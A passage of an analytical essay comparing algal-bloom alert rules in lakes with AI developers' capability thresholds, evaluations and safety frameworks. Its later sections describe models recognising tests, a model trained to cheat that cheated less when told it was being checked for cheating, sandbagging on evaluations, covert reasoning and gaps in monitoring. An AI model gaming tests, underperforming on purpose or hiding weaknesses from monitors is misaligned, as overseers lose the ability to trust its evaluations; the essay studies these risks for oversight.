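The bloom frequency is the plain average of these shares. In the toolkit's worked example, they are 16.9%, 18.2%, 6.1% and 9.6%, which average 12.7%. The toolkit treats an average of 10% as the natural level and converts the result into a ratio:

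(100 − 12.7) ÷ (100 − 10) = 0.97

A ratio of 1 means that the coast matches its natural condition, so 0.97 is very good.

But an average of 10% can hide the fact that one indicator often passes its threshold. The toolkit uses only three of the indicators in northern waters. Suppose a single species there exceeds 250,000 cells per litre in 30% of samples and the other two indicators never pass their thresholds. The average is 10% and the ratio is exactly 1, as if nothing unusual had happened.

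The indicators also overlap. In the south, any sample with more than a million *Phaeocystis* cells per litre also has more than a million cells in total, so a *Phaeocystis* bloom counts at least twice. Weighting the indicators equally in the average therefore gives some kinds of bloom more weight than others.

These compromises are reasonable for the toolkit's purpose of detecting the effects of excess nutrients. All four indicators respond to excess nutrients, so averaging them follows the advice of Borja and colleagues. The method would not protect people who eat shellfish well, because *Alexandrium* can be dangerous at a tiny fraction of 250,000 cells per litre.

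The toolkit also produces ratios for the amount of phytoplankton and for its seasonal pattern, which are 0.56 and 0.67 in the worked example. The 2009 document gives no formula for combining them with the bloom ratio of 0.97. Averaging all three would give 0.73, while taking the worst would give 0.56.

### WHO's alert levels

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on cyanobacteria takes a staged approach. As the amount of cyanobacteria increases, the authorities do more. These are the current levels for swimming and other recreation:

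| Level | Biovolume of cyanobacteria (cubic millimetres per litre) | Chlorophyll-a where cyanobacteria dominate (micrograms per litre) | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | 1–4 | 3–12 | Inspect the water more often |
| Alert Level 1 | 4–8 | 12–24 | Inform the public and watch for scums |
| Alert Level 2 | Above 8 | Above 24 | Warn against bathing or restrict it |

The top level comes from the limit of 24 micrograms of microcystin per litre. WHO assumes that even a very toxic bloom contains no more than about 1 microgram of microcystin per microgram of chlorophyll, or 3 micrograms per cubic millimetre of cells. Water with up to 24 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre, or up to 8 cubic millimetres of cyanobacteria per litre, should therefore be within the toxin limit.

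The alert levels for drinking-water sources are lower. Alert Level 1 starts at 0.3 cubic millimetres of biovolume or 1 microgram of chlorophyll per litre, and Alert Level 2 at 4 cubic millimetres or 12 micrograms. By the same calculation, the two levels correspond to WHO's lifetime and short-term limits for microcystin, respectively.

This is mainly a "screen then confirm" scheme. Most blooms contain much less toxin than WHO assumes, so an authority that measures the toxin and finds little can relax its restrictions. An authority without a laboratory can still act on the biovolume or chlorophyll alone. In effect, WHO treats the water as dangerous until someone shows that it isn't, which is the opposite of how the British officials decided whether to fail a lake.

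The scheme also contains an "all are needed" rule, because the chlorophyll levels apply only where cyanobacteria dominate. Someone therefore has to identify the algae, under a microscope or in some other way. Without this condition, an authority could close a beach because of harmless green algae. Biovolume and chlorophyll are alternatives, so an authority can use whichever it is able to measure and doesn't have to measure both and act on the worse result.

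Staging reduces the consequences of an error. The August 2018 bloom at Lake Erken in Sweden, with 1.1 cubic millimetres of algae and almost 12 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre, would have reached only the Vigilance Level, even if cyanobacteria had dominated. A false alarm at that level would have led to a few extra inspections. Scotland's shellfish programme is staged similarly.

### Anthropic's "either/or" threshold

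AI developers also use these rules, though they seldom describe them that way. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an "any one" rule with an "all" rule inside it. Either full replacement of the company's researchers or a dramatic acceleration of progress meets the threshold. To count, the acceleration must both double the rate of progress and be plausibly linked to automation.

The rule's two routes reduce misses, because AI might greatly speed up research long before it could replace everyone who does it. Requiring two conditions for the acceleration route reduces false alarms, because progress might also double after a company buys far more computing power.

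Both requirements must be met, so if progress is slightly below double, even overwhelming evidence that AI caused the acceleration won't satisfy the condition. An average would let a strong result on one requirement make up for a weak result on the other, but the policy doesn't allow this. It also doesn't specify which tests should measure the overall rate of progress or how to combine them, so someone has to decide that before applying the rule.

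Anthropic also combines two conditions to decide when outsiders must review its risk reports. A full external review is mandatory when a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version also leaves out so much that readers couldn't properly assess it. The second condition is met if the chief executive, the executive responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, thinks it is. Because any one of them is enough, it is harder for one person to prevent a review by insisting that the omissions are minor. The company can also arrange a review when the policy doesn't require one.

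### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, uses a "screen then confirm" scheme. The company starts with "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests it can run on many versions of a model. It decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. It can then check the results with "deep dives", such as questioning by specialists, laboratory studies or assessments by outside organisations.

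After the screen, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and either judges whether the model has reached the threshold or asks for a deep dive. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The framework has no formula for mixed results, such as when a model reaches the pass mark on three automated tests but specialists find it unhelpful.

OpenAI doesn't always wait for a second test to confirm a worrying result. It treated such a result as sufficient reason to apply precautionary safeguards to ChatGPT agent, as a water authority does when it closes a beach before the toxin results arrive. Acting before confirmation makes it less likely that a slow or insensitive second test will cause a miss.

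Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also serve as a screen. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold itself, but said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. As with WHO's Vigilance Level, the first response was closer attention, and stronger measures depended on further evidence.

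Both schemes depend on the screen being sensitive. A capable model may score low if the tester doesn't give it suitable tools or enough time, and then nobody might order the closer examination that would have revealed its ability. A developer can reduce this risk by setting the alert threshold low or by closely examining a few models that don't trigger the alert.

### What the EU code of practice asks for

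The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models that pose systemic risk, lists four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The code applies an "any one" rule across these risks, much like "one out, all out". A developer has to judge each risk separately, as well as the overall risk, and should go ahead only if all are acceptable. For example, a model's excellent result on resisting manipulation can't offset a serious biological risk.

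Within each risk, the code has no such rule. Developers must define measurable risk tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and allow a safety margin. They must also gather several kinds of evidence, including model evaluations, analysis of how harm could occur, and monitoring after release. But they choose how to combine this evidence into a risk estimate, and they propose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. Two signatories with identical test results could therefore reach different conclusions while both following the code.

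This arrangement resembles Ellis's plan at the 2007 meeting to pool the measures of each pressure and then apply "one out, all out" across the pressures, but Ellis had a formula for the pooling.

### Arguments in place of formulas

Developers have a good reason for not using the formulas above, which need detection and false-alarm rates. Nobody knows these rates for most dangerous-capability evaluations, because there is no large collection of models already known to be dangerous or safe. A developer could still adopt a simple rule, such as "act if the model exceeds the pass mark on any two of these five tests", but couldn't calculate how often the rule would be wrong.

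One alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, provides a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. A safety case can take account of details that an average would lose, such as one test being much more realistic than another. It can also work like "one out, all out". If the conclusion depends on a model being unable to do any of several things, evidence that it can do one of them defeats the argument, whatever the results for the others.

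Someone still has to decide how strong the argument must be, and Anthropic has set different standards at different times. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out a danger, which is like failing a lake unless the evidence shows it is healthy. In August 2026 it relied on a central estimate just below double and did not declare the research threshold met, which is closer to judging the lake by the measured value alone. Under the earlier standard, the same evidence might well have led to the opposite decision.

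At Anthropic, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy make the final decision on a risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Each extra approver can block the decision to go ahead, so adding one works like adding a test under the "any one" rule. As with tests, the protection is greatest if the approvers judge independently, and much weaker if they all rely on the same briefing.

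The British officials agreed that regulators should settle the combination rule before they see the data, a safeguard that doesn't require any detection rates. Otherwise regulators could apply "one out, all out", dislike the answer, and switch to pooling. Ellis records that the officials called this principle "Cake's Law", after the saying that you can't have your cake and eat it. OpenAI's preset scores for its automated tests follow the principle in part. Anthropic can't fully follow it until it can specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

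## Whether a single metric would miss a dangerous shift

A combination rule is worth having only if there is a good reason to use several metrics. The usual reason is that someone who relied on one metric could miss a dangerous change. That argument has five premises:

1. A dangerous shift can come about in more than one way.
2. Every available metric fails to give warning of at least one kind of shift.
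3. Different metrics miss different shifts.
4. The extra false alarms are worth putting up with.
5. What is true of lakes in these respects is also true of AI models.

The evidence for the first two premises is good. The third is only partly true, and its exceptions matter most for AI. Whether the fourth is true depends largely on what people do after an alarm. The fifth holds for some features of lakes but not others.

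### Different kinds of shift

Fertiliser is the best-known cause of blooms, but ecologists can transform a lake without adding any. Carpenter's team (2011) gradually added top predators to a lake over three years while monitoring an untouched lake next to it. *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) identifies the predators as largemouth bass. Bass eat small fish, and small fish eat the tiny animals that graze on algae, so a lake with more bass tends to have more grazers and less algae. Overfishing the bass could have the opposite effect, and a manager who measured only nutrients would get no warning of it.

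Shifts also happen in different ways. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) distinguishes a slow drift towards a tipping point from three other cases: a random disturbance that pushes the ecosystem past that point early, conditions that change faster than the ecosystem can adjust, and a sudden shock from outside.

AI developers also expect several kinds of danger. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed sabotage by AI models, automated research, and the production of known and new weapons. It listed eight pathways for sabotage alone, including a model undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Mowshowitz (2026) finds such a list useful but objects that ruling out eight pathways doesn't rule out the ones nobody thought of.

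Even a single hazard, such as automated AI research, can arise in more than one way. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that AI could greatly speed up progress by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the direction of research.

### The search for a universal warning sign

Chlorophyll readings miss toxic algae that are dangerous at low densities, and toxin tests miss non-toxic blooms that will use up the water's oxygen. Another metric might not have such a gap, and ecologists have looked for one that would warn of almost any abrupt change in a lake, whatever the cause.

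Their idea is to measure how quickly the lake recovers from small disturbances, such as a windy day. Recovery slows down as a lake approaches a tipping point, which ecologists call critical slowing down:

recovery time = 1 ÷ rate at which disturbances fade

If disturbances fade at a rate of 0.5 per day, the recovery time is two days. At 0.05 per day it is 20 days, and at the tipping point the rate is zero, so the lake doesn't recover.

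Researchers can observe this slowing without disturbing the lake themselves, because the weather constantly disturbs it. As recovery slows, the effects of successive disturbances accumulate, so the readings vary more widely and their standard deviation rises. Each reading also resembles the previous one more closely, so the correlation between successive readings, called autocorrelation, approaches 1.

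Suppose half the effect of a windy day on a lake's chlorophyll remains the next day, so that about 3% is left after five days. If the lake becomes less resilient and 90% remains from one day to the next, 59% is left after five days. The autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the standard deviation roughly doubles under the same weather. Average chlorophyll may not change at all, so a manager who only compared the average with a fixed cut-off would miss the loss of resilience.

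Carpenter's team found warning signs of this kind more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing. Other experiments have since tested whether the same signs precede blooms.

### Experiments in fertilised lakes

For *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), a team led by Michael Pace gradually fertilised one lake, fertilised a second continuously and left a third alone. The team stopped adding nutrients to the first lake when its indicators exceeded alarm levels set in advance. Its algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH soon fell to levels similar to those in the unfertilised lake, while the continuously fertilised lake had a large bloom. Pace told the University of Virginia that the warnings had come more than two weeks before the bloom.

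This is a single reversal, and the researchers controlled the fertiliser supply. A manager with two weeks' warning usually can't stop runoff from every farm upstream. The paper recommends keeping excess nutrients out of lakes as the safer approach.

*Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* (2018) covers six lake-years of fertilisation. The researchers tracked the standard deviation and autocorrelation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen. They used quickest detection, which compares the lake with an unfertilised one, adds up evidence of change as readings come in, and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. Blooms occurred in five of the six lake-years, and at least one indicator gave a warning 1 to 57 days before each bloom.

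The perfect record is less impressive because an alarm from any one indicator was enough to count. With several indicators running all summer, one of them could raise an alarm by chance, and an alarm 57 days early may have little to do with the bloom that follows. One day's notice leaves time for little more than posting a warning sign.

The record of warnings also depends on how the data are analyzed. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) presented an earlier version of the results in which one bloom came without warning. It also reported that larger blooms set off more indicators. This is reassuring about the largest blooms, but a small bloom of a very toxic species could still arrive with little notice.

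*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* describes a later fertilisation experiment that, unlike the others, measured how often the alarms were false. The researchers combined its results with records from past experiments, including lakes that had received no nutrients. For standard deviation, the alarm rate was 2.5 to 8.3 times higher when a lake was heading for a bloom than when it wasn't, depending on the variable. For autocorrelation, no variable had a higher rate of true alarms than of false ones.

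Autocorrelation therefore failed in practice, although in theory it should rise along with standard deviation. Even a perfect measure of recovery time would give no warning of a sudden outside shock, because the lake's recovery doesn't slow beforehand. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that in some models recovery speeds up before a shift, so autocorrelation and standard deviation both fall. Slowing recovery, the best candidate for a universal warning sign, can thus miss some shifts, which supports the second premise for lakes.

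### Whether lake metrics miss different things

Two imperfect metrics are better than one only if they fail in different cases. The lake experiments provide some evidence that they do. In one fertilised lake with dark, stained water, autocorrelation rose within about two weeks, but standard deviation did not rise significantly until day 80. No cyanobacterial bloom followed. Someone relying on autocorrelation alone would have had a false alarm, which the standard deviation would have helped to correct.

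Measures of how readings vary across a lake have a mixed record. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that these measures changed before a bloom in a fertilised lake but did not change in an unfertilised lake. In the later experiment that tested false alarms, similar measures gave little or no warning, even though standard deviation over time worked well. *Evaluation of temporal and spatial indicators of regime shifts in shallow lakes* reports that, in lakes already very rich in nutrients, the spread of oxygen and pH readings across the water did not signal a second bloom, because algae were not the only organisms affecting those readings.

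The broadest test used ordinary monitoring records instead of experiments. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined phytoplankton and zooplankton, the small animals that drift in the water, separately in nine lakes. They found four shifts that looked like true tipping points, two in phytoplankton (Lake Kinneret and Lake Washington) and two in zooplankton (Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona). No lake had one in both groups, so monitoring only one group would have missed two of the four.

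O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether combining several records would make the warnings more reliable. The table shows how often each method correctly classified a record as heading for a tipping point or not:

| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several records combined, using all data to date | 59% | 71% |
| One record, using all data to date | 57% | 67% |
| One record, using only a recent stretch | About 50% | 29% |
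| Machine-learning model, one record | About 41% | About 41% |

Combining records helped by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and the uncertainty range for each of the four best figures included 50%, the rate at which guessing would be right. The results also overstate how well the methods perform, because the researchers chose the data preparation that worked best for each one.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that monitoring one representative variable is unlikely to be enough. Their data support this, but also suggest that adding more weak indicators of the same type helps little. A manager gains more from measuring zooplankton as well as phytoplankton than from calculating a third statistic from the same phytoplankton record.

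### Tests that models have outgrown

An AI capability test saturates once strong models all score close to the maximum. Water managers rarely have this problem with their metrics, but a chlorophyll probe that could read no higher than 50 micrograms per litre would have it. The probe would show that a lake had a lot of algae but not whether the amount had doubled since last week.

In February 2026, Anthropic already expected to need new ways of assessing automated research as the existing ones saturated. By April, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, the model had outperformed the best people on every task in the company's automated research tests, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, hugobowne's summary of the company's technical report. In August, Anthropic said that its clearest evaluations no longer detected gains in capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133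 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

A saturated test can still show that a model has certain skills, but it can't show that the model falls short of a higher threshold. Anthropic had to rely on other evidence for that. In April it used its employees' experience of working with Mythos Preview, the trend in its general capability index, and a survey of 18 staff, only one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher.

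By August Anthropic also had a new test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems the company had met in its own research and already solved. The company left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so that stronger models would have room to improve, and estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on CoBench, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an internal system that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of ordinary progress. Someone who followed only the index would have thought that little had changed and missed the rise of 12.5 percentage points on CoBench since Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for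 internal research and didn't try to give it a wide range of general skills.

This is a good example of two AI metrics with different gaps. However, when Anthropic built CoBench, it removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably. This lowers that model's score more than the score of an equally able model with different strengths. Comparing Model 2 with Mythos Preview may therefore exaggerate the improvement, and comparing it with Mythos 5 is probably fairer.

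The new test did not settle whether progress had doubled. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic judged in August that it had not yet done so, but was "less confident" in this than before.

### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

METR's review of the February report shows how much can depend on one remaining metric. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Most of its tests of whether a model could work independently had saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

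The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as 16 who put it at zero. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

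Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted that as a "no".

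METR had no reason to think the company had pressed its staff hard, but noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. The survey also included a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out. One of its tables covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, which might have encouraged low estimates.

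METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The public had also used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research.

The review supports the case for several metrics, since evidence from outside the company made up for a weak survey. But evidence from public use comes only after a release, so it couldn't have helped Anthropic decide whether to release Opus 4.6. It won't be available for Model 2 at all, because Anthropic doesn't plan to release that model, according to Axios.

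### When all the tests fail together

A dangerous model could also score low on every test, which is the most serious problem for the third premise. The testers might prepare poorly, for example by using a bad prompt or leaving out a tool, which could lower its scores in biology, programming and research. The model might also recognise the tests and behave differently.

Suppose a company has five independent tests, each of which would detect a dangerous model 60% of the time. At least one of them would detect it 99% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that something has pushed all five scores below their thresholds, the detection rate drops to about 79%, and adding more tests with the same weakness could not raise it above 80%.

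Evidence suggests that models often recognise when they are being tested. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives a rate of 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Such rates depend heavily on how realistic the tests are, and a model that recognises a test won't necessarily do worse on it.

An Anthropic experiment described in the August 2026 report gives clearer evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek a high score by any means, including cheating. They then gave it a programming test on which it often cheated. When they described the test as a check for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour in this case. The same description made no significant difference to the model without the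 extra training.

Anthropic had trained this model to chase rewards, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. The effect was also inconsistent. In two other cases, the model kept cheating after the researchers told it about the test. Anthropic argues that test recognition only partly undermines its assessments of whether its models behave as intended. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them much more, especially if a model were dangerous, because a dangerous model would have the most reason to behave well when watched.

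Most dangerous-capability evaluations measure ability rather than behaviour such as cheating. To mislead them, a model would have to give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A saturated test offers some reassurance, because a model that gets almost everything right can't be hiding much ability on that test. It might still sandbag on a harder test where a high score would lead to restrictions.

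Evidence that doesn't come from tests can have the same weakness. METR was especially sceptical that employees could judge the upper limits of a model they had not used for long. If nobody has yet worked out how to get the best from a new model, the staff survey will underestimate it just as the tests do.

Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage also depends heavily on one claim. In August the company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as reasoning without revealing it in their written thoughts, and acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

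Some metrics don't depend on how a model behaves in a test. One is the amount of computation used to train the model, which is a poor guide to specific abilities but stays the same even if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Records of ordinary work are also useful, because a model may not know which of its tasks someone will check. Anthropic uses other Claude models to search its records of internal use for signs of deception or sabotage.

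Anthropic concedes that these checks leave gaps a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. When the company asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, neither mentioned the known ways of disabling it. That is mildly reassuring, but the question was a test, and a model that wanted to exploit a weakness would have had good reason not to mention it.

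The third premise therefore needs a qualification. A developer with five sets of biology questions gains little protection from adding a sixth if the same team runs them all in the same way. Adding records of real use, or a second team with its own prompts and tools, is more likely to reveal what the first five missed.

### Whether the false alarms are worth it

More metrics usually mean more false alarms, and even a good metric can produce many when real danger is uncommon. Standard deviation was the best indicator in the fertilised lakes. If one lake in ten were heading for a bloom, and alarms occurred at the relative rates measured in those experiments, only 22% to 48% of the alarms would be true, depending on the variable. If half the lakes were heading for a bloom, 71% to 89% of the alarms would be true.

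Adding autocorrelation under an "any one suffices" rule would worsen the first figure, because autocorrelation gave false alarms at least as often as true ones. However much people fear a miss, the fourth premise can't justify adding a metric that performs no better than chance.

The machine-learning model in the nine-lake study is an extreme case. One version correctly identified 92% of the monthly records that were heading for a tipping point, but only 20% of those that weren't. The study had 44 records that were heading for one and 242 that weren't, so at those rates the model would give about 40 correct warnings and 194 false ones. O'Brien and colleagues say it could still be useful if missing a shift would do more harm than intervening unnecessarily.

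How much an unnecessary intervention costs depends on what the threshold requires. For automated research, Anthropic's policy calls for four main measures by the time its models reach the threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security;
- comprehensive records of all important AI development, which AI would search for threats;
- systematic assessments of how Claude behaves, including study of its internal workings;
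- internal testing that finds ways around Claude's safeguards better than outside participants in its bug bounty programmes do.

If the company declared the threshold met six months too early, it would do this work six months before it needed to. That would take money and staff from other projects, but most of the work would be useful anyway. The fourth premise is therefore fairly strong for this threshold. It would be much weaker if crossing the threshold meant stopping all training.

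Filtering out false alarms too aggressively can hide real problems. Anthropic's monitoring system has a second stage that filters out common false alarms so that researchers can review around 50 records a week by hand. Mowshowitz reports that this stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones. Repeated misbehaviour would probably still come to light if the filter discarded true alarms at random, but if those alarms had something in common, it could hide the same kind of problem every time.

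### How far lakes resemble AI models

The lake evidence can support conclusions about AI only where lakes and AI systems are alike, and they differ in at least four ways that affect the argument.

Blooms recur, so managers can check their thresholds against past outcomes, as Scotland's shellfish scientists did. AI developers have no comparable record, so they can't know which metric is best, which strengthens the case for using several. But they also can't show that an extra metric catches real dangers instead of just adding false alarms, so they have less reason to trust any particular way of combining metrics.

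Ecologists can also cause a bloom on purpose and compare the result with an untouched lake. *Using the Theory of Alternate States in Ecosystems*, a study of three Ohio lakes in 2023, found that quickest detection gave alarms before the peaks of both blooms in one lake when a bloom-free lake was the baseline. The method depends on a suitable baseline, so the researchers had to check whether each lake could serve as one. An AI developer has only older or weaker models for comparison, and can't create a real catastrophe to test its alarms. The detection and false-alarm rates from lakes therefore don't apply to AI, although the general point that different metrics miss different changes still does.

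Taking a water sample doesn't change how much toxin cyanobacteria make, so sampling won't cause two sound methods with unrelated weaknesses to fail together. An AI model may respond to testing, however, and one that recognises tests could underperform on many of them at once. This is a reason to add other kinds of evidence rather than simply more tests, and it makes the choice of metrics more important than their number.

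Finally, AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, whereas a public authority normally sets the limits for water, even though some water companies test their own. The Next Web reports that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from any model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to only those that could replace scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but Anthropic has to explain its timing, just as a lake owner would after raising the toxin limit when the lake was about to exceed it.

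Developers can use their discretion in interpreting results as well as in setting thresholds. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, its capability index was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the calculation. The company attributed the change to advances by human researchers and concluded that the model had not met the research threshold. That explanation may have been right, but the extra metric had provided a possible warning, and Anthropic was interpreting it for its own model.

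This freedom makes several metrics both more useful and easier to abuse. It is harder for a company to train its models to do well or badly on ten metrics than on one, but a company with ten can emphasise whichever three are most reassuring. Outsiders can guard against this only if they see all the results. METR recommended that Anthropic also consider reporting how the efficiency of its training methods changes over time and how much it spends on the various inputs to AI research. Neither depends on how a model performs in a test or how an employee interprets a survey question.

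## The case for a single metric

A company that has publicly promised to act on one number has little room to choose among its results. The full argument for a single metric has four steps:

1. A threshold restrains a developer only if the developer fixes it before seeing the results.
2. A developer with several metrics and no fixed rule for combining them can choose which results to believe.
3. One shared number lets outsiders compare developers.
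4. AI test scores tend to rise and fall together, so one number carries most of the information.

If all four claims are true, developers should agree on one number and set a limit on it in advance. The first two are largely right, but they support any rule fixed in advance, including one that uses several metrics. The case for a single number therefore depends mainly on the other two.

### Fixing the threshold first

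When Anthropic wrote its original policy in 2023, it hoped that the evidence from crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it conceded that this had mostly not happened. The levels it had set in advance were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

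Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

A supporter of a single metric would reply that the thresholds were ambiguous because Anthropic wrote them in words. Nobody can say exactly where "significantly help" begins. If the company had promised to act once a model scored 60% on a specific biology test, everyone could have seen when that happened.

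But the biology tests also show the limits of a single number. If the quick tests had had a pass mark, everyone would have agreed that the models had passed, but they would have known little more about whether the models were dangerous. They would have argued about whether the pass mark was in the right place instead of whether a model had reached it. A pass mark still helps to restrain a developer, which has to act while that argument goes on, but it does less to persuade a sceptical government.

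Vague thresholds are a bigger problem when a developer has much to lose by crossing them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund describe a perverse incentive that Anthropic saw in its own earlier policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to say it had reached one.

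Anthropic has also changed the thresholds themselves. The next threshold for AI research used to be a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By July it had reworded that threshold too, with a different baseline and a separate condition for replacing all its researchers.

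Williams and Freund at first criticised the February changes but came to view them more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't keep. Their point also applies to numerical thresholds, since a developer can rewrite those as well as descriptive ones.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did something like this. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. When xAI published the final framework in August, the thresholds were gone. A draft isn't a promise, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change. But because the draft was specific, outsiders could show that Grok 4 had passed its limits, which would have been much harder with a phrase such as "meaningful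 uplift". A number can't stop a developer from retreating, but it makes the retreat easier to see.

### How few thresholds have numbers

Stelling and colleagues also graded how far twelve developers had quantified their capability thresholds, on a scale where 0% means that a framework doesn't mention something and 10% means that it barely acknowledges it. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or below. Numerical targets for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them, were even rarer, and no developer scored above 10%. OpenAI stood out for its self-improvement threshold, which requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time.

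Developers that define severe harm with numbers can set very different thresholds. xAI's definition requires more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI's requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept.

The grades measure what a framework contains, so a developer could score well with a threshold too high to catch anything. For example, xAI's final framework set a precise but very undemanding limit for deploying a model, requiring only that it lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK.

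Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, made a more useful commitment in 2024. It promised that once one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, it would put a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations in place before substantial further development or public release. Outsiders can run the same test, and a false alarm would only lead to more testing. But Magic used the score only to decide when other tests were needed. A developer of biological models would also need a different trigger, because a DNA model such as Evo 2 would score about zero on LiveCodeBench however good it was at designing viruses.

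### Choosing which result to believe

Several metrics can leave swimmers less safe than a single metric that the manager must act on, if the manager has discretion to dismiss alarms. In the earlier example of 100 dangerous lakes, one fairly weak metric identified 60 of them, while four such metrics identified only 13 under the rule that all four must agree. A manager who can dismiss any alarm as a quirk of the instrument is close to applying that rule, whatever the official policy, because one reassuring reading is enough to justify doing nothing.

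AI developers are free to decide what a change in a capability metric means. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic attributed the faster rise in its capability index to its human researchers. It could do this because no rule required it to act on the index.

However, restraint depends on fixing the rule, and a fixed rule can bind a developer to several metrics as firmly as to one. If the same manager had to act whenever any two of the four metrics raised an alarm, the manager would identify 82 of the 100 dangerous lakes, with fewer false alarms than under the single metric and no more discretion than before.

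A single metric still has practical advantages. A rule with five tests has five pass marks to negotiate, and tests saturate as models improve. Each time a developer replaces a saturated test, it can loosen the rule. Some single metrics last longer. OpenAI has tracked perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, since at least 2019, and there is still room for it to fall. However, a rule with several tests could make an outside body responsible for replacing old ones.

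Brundage and colleagues similarly propose letting independent auditors choose the metrics and criteria, instead of only checking those a company has selected, and protecting those criteria against gaming. California's law takes a lighter approach. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. Developers may still choose the metrics under that arrangement.

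### Comparing developers

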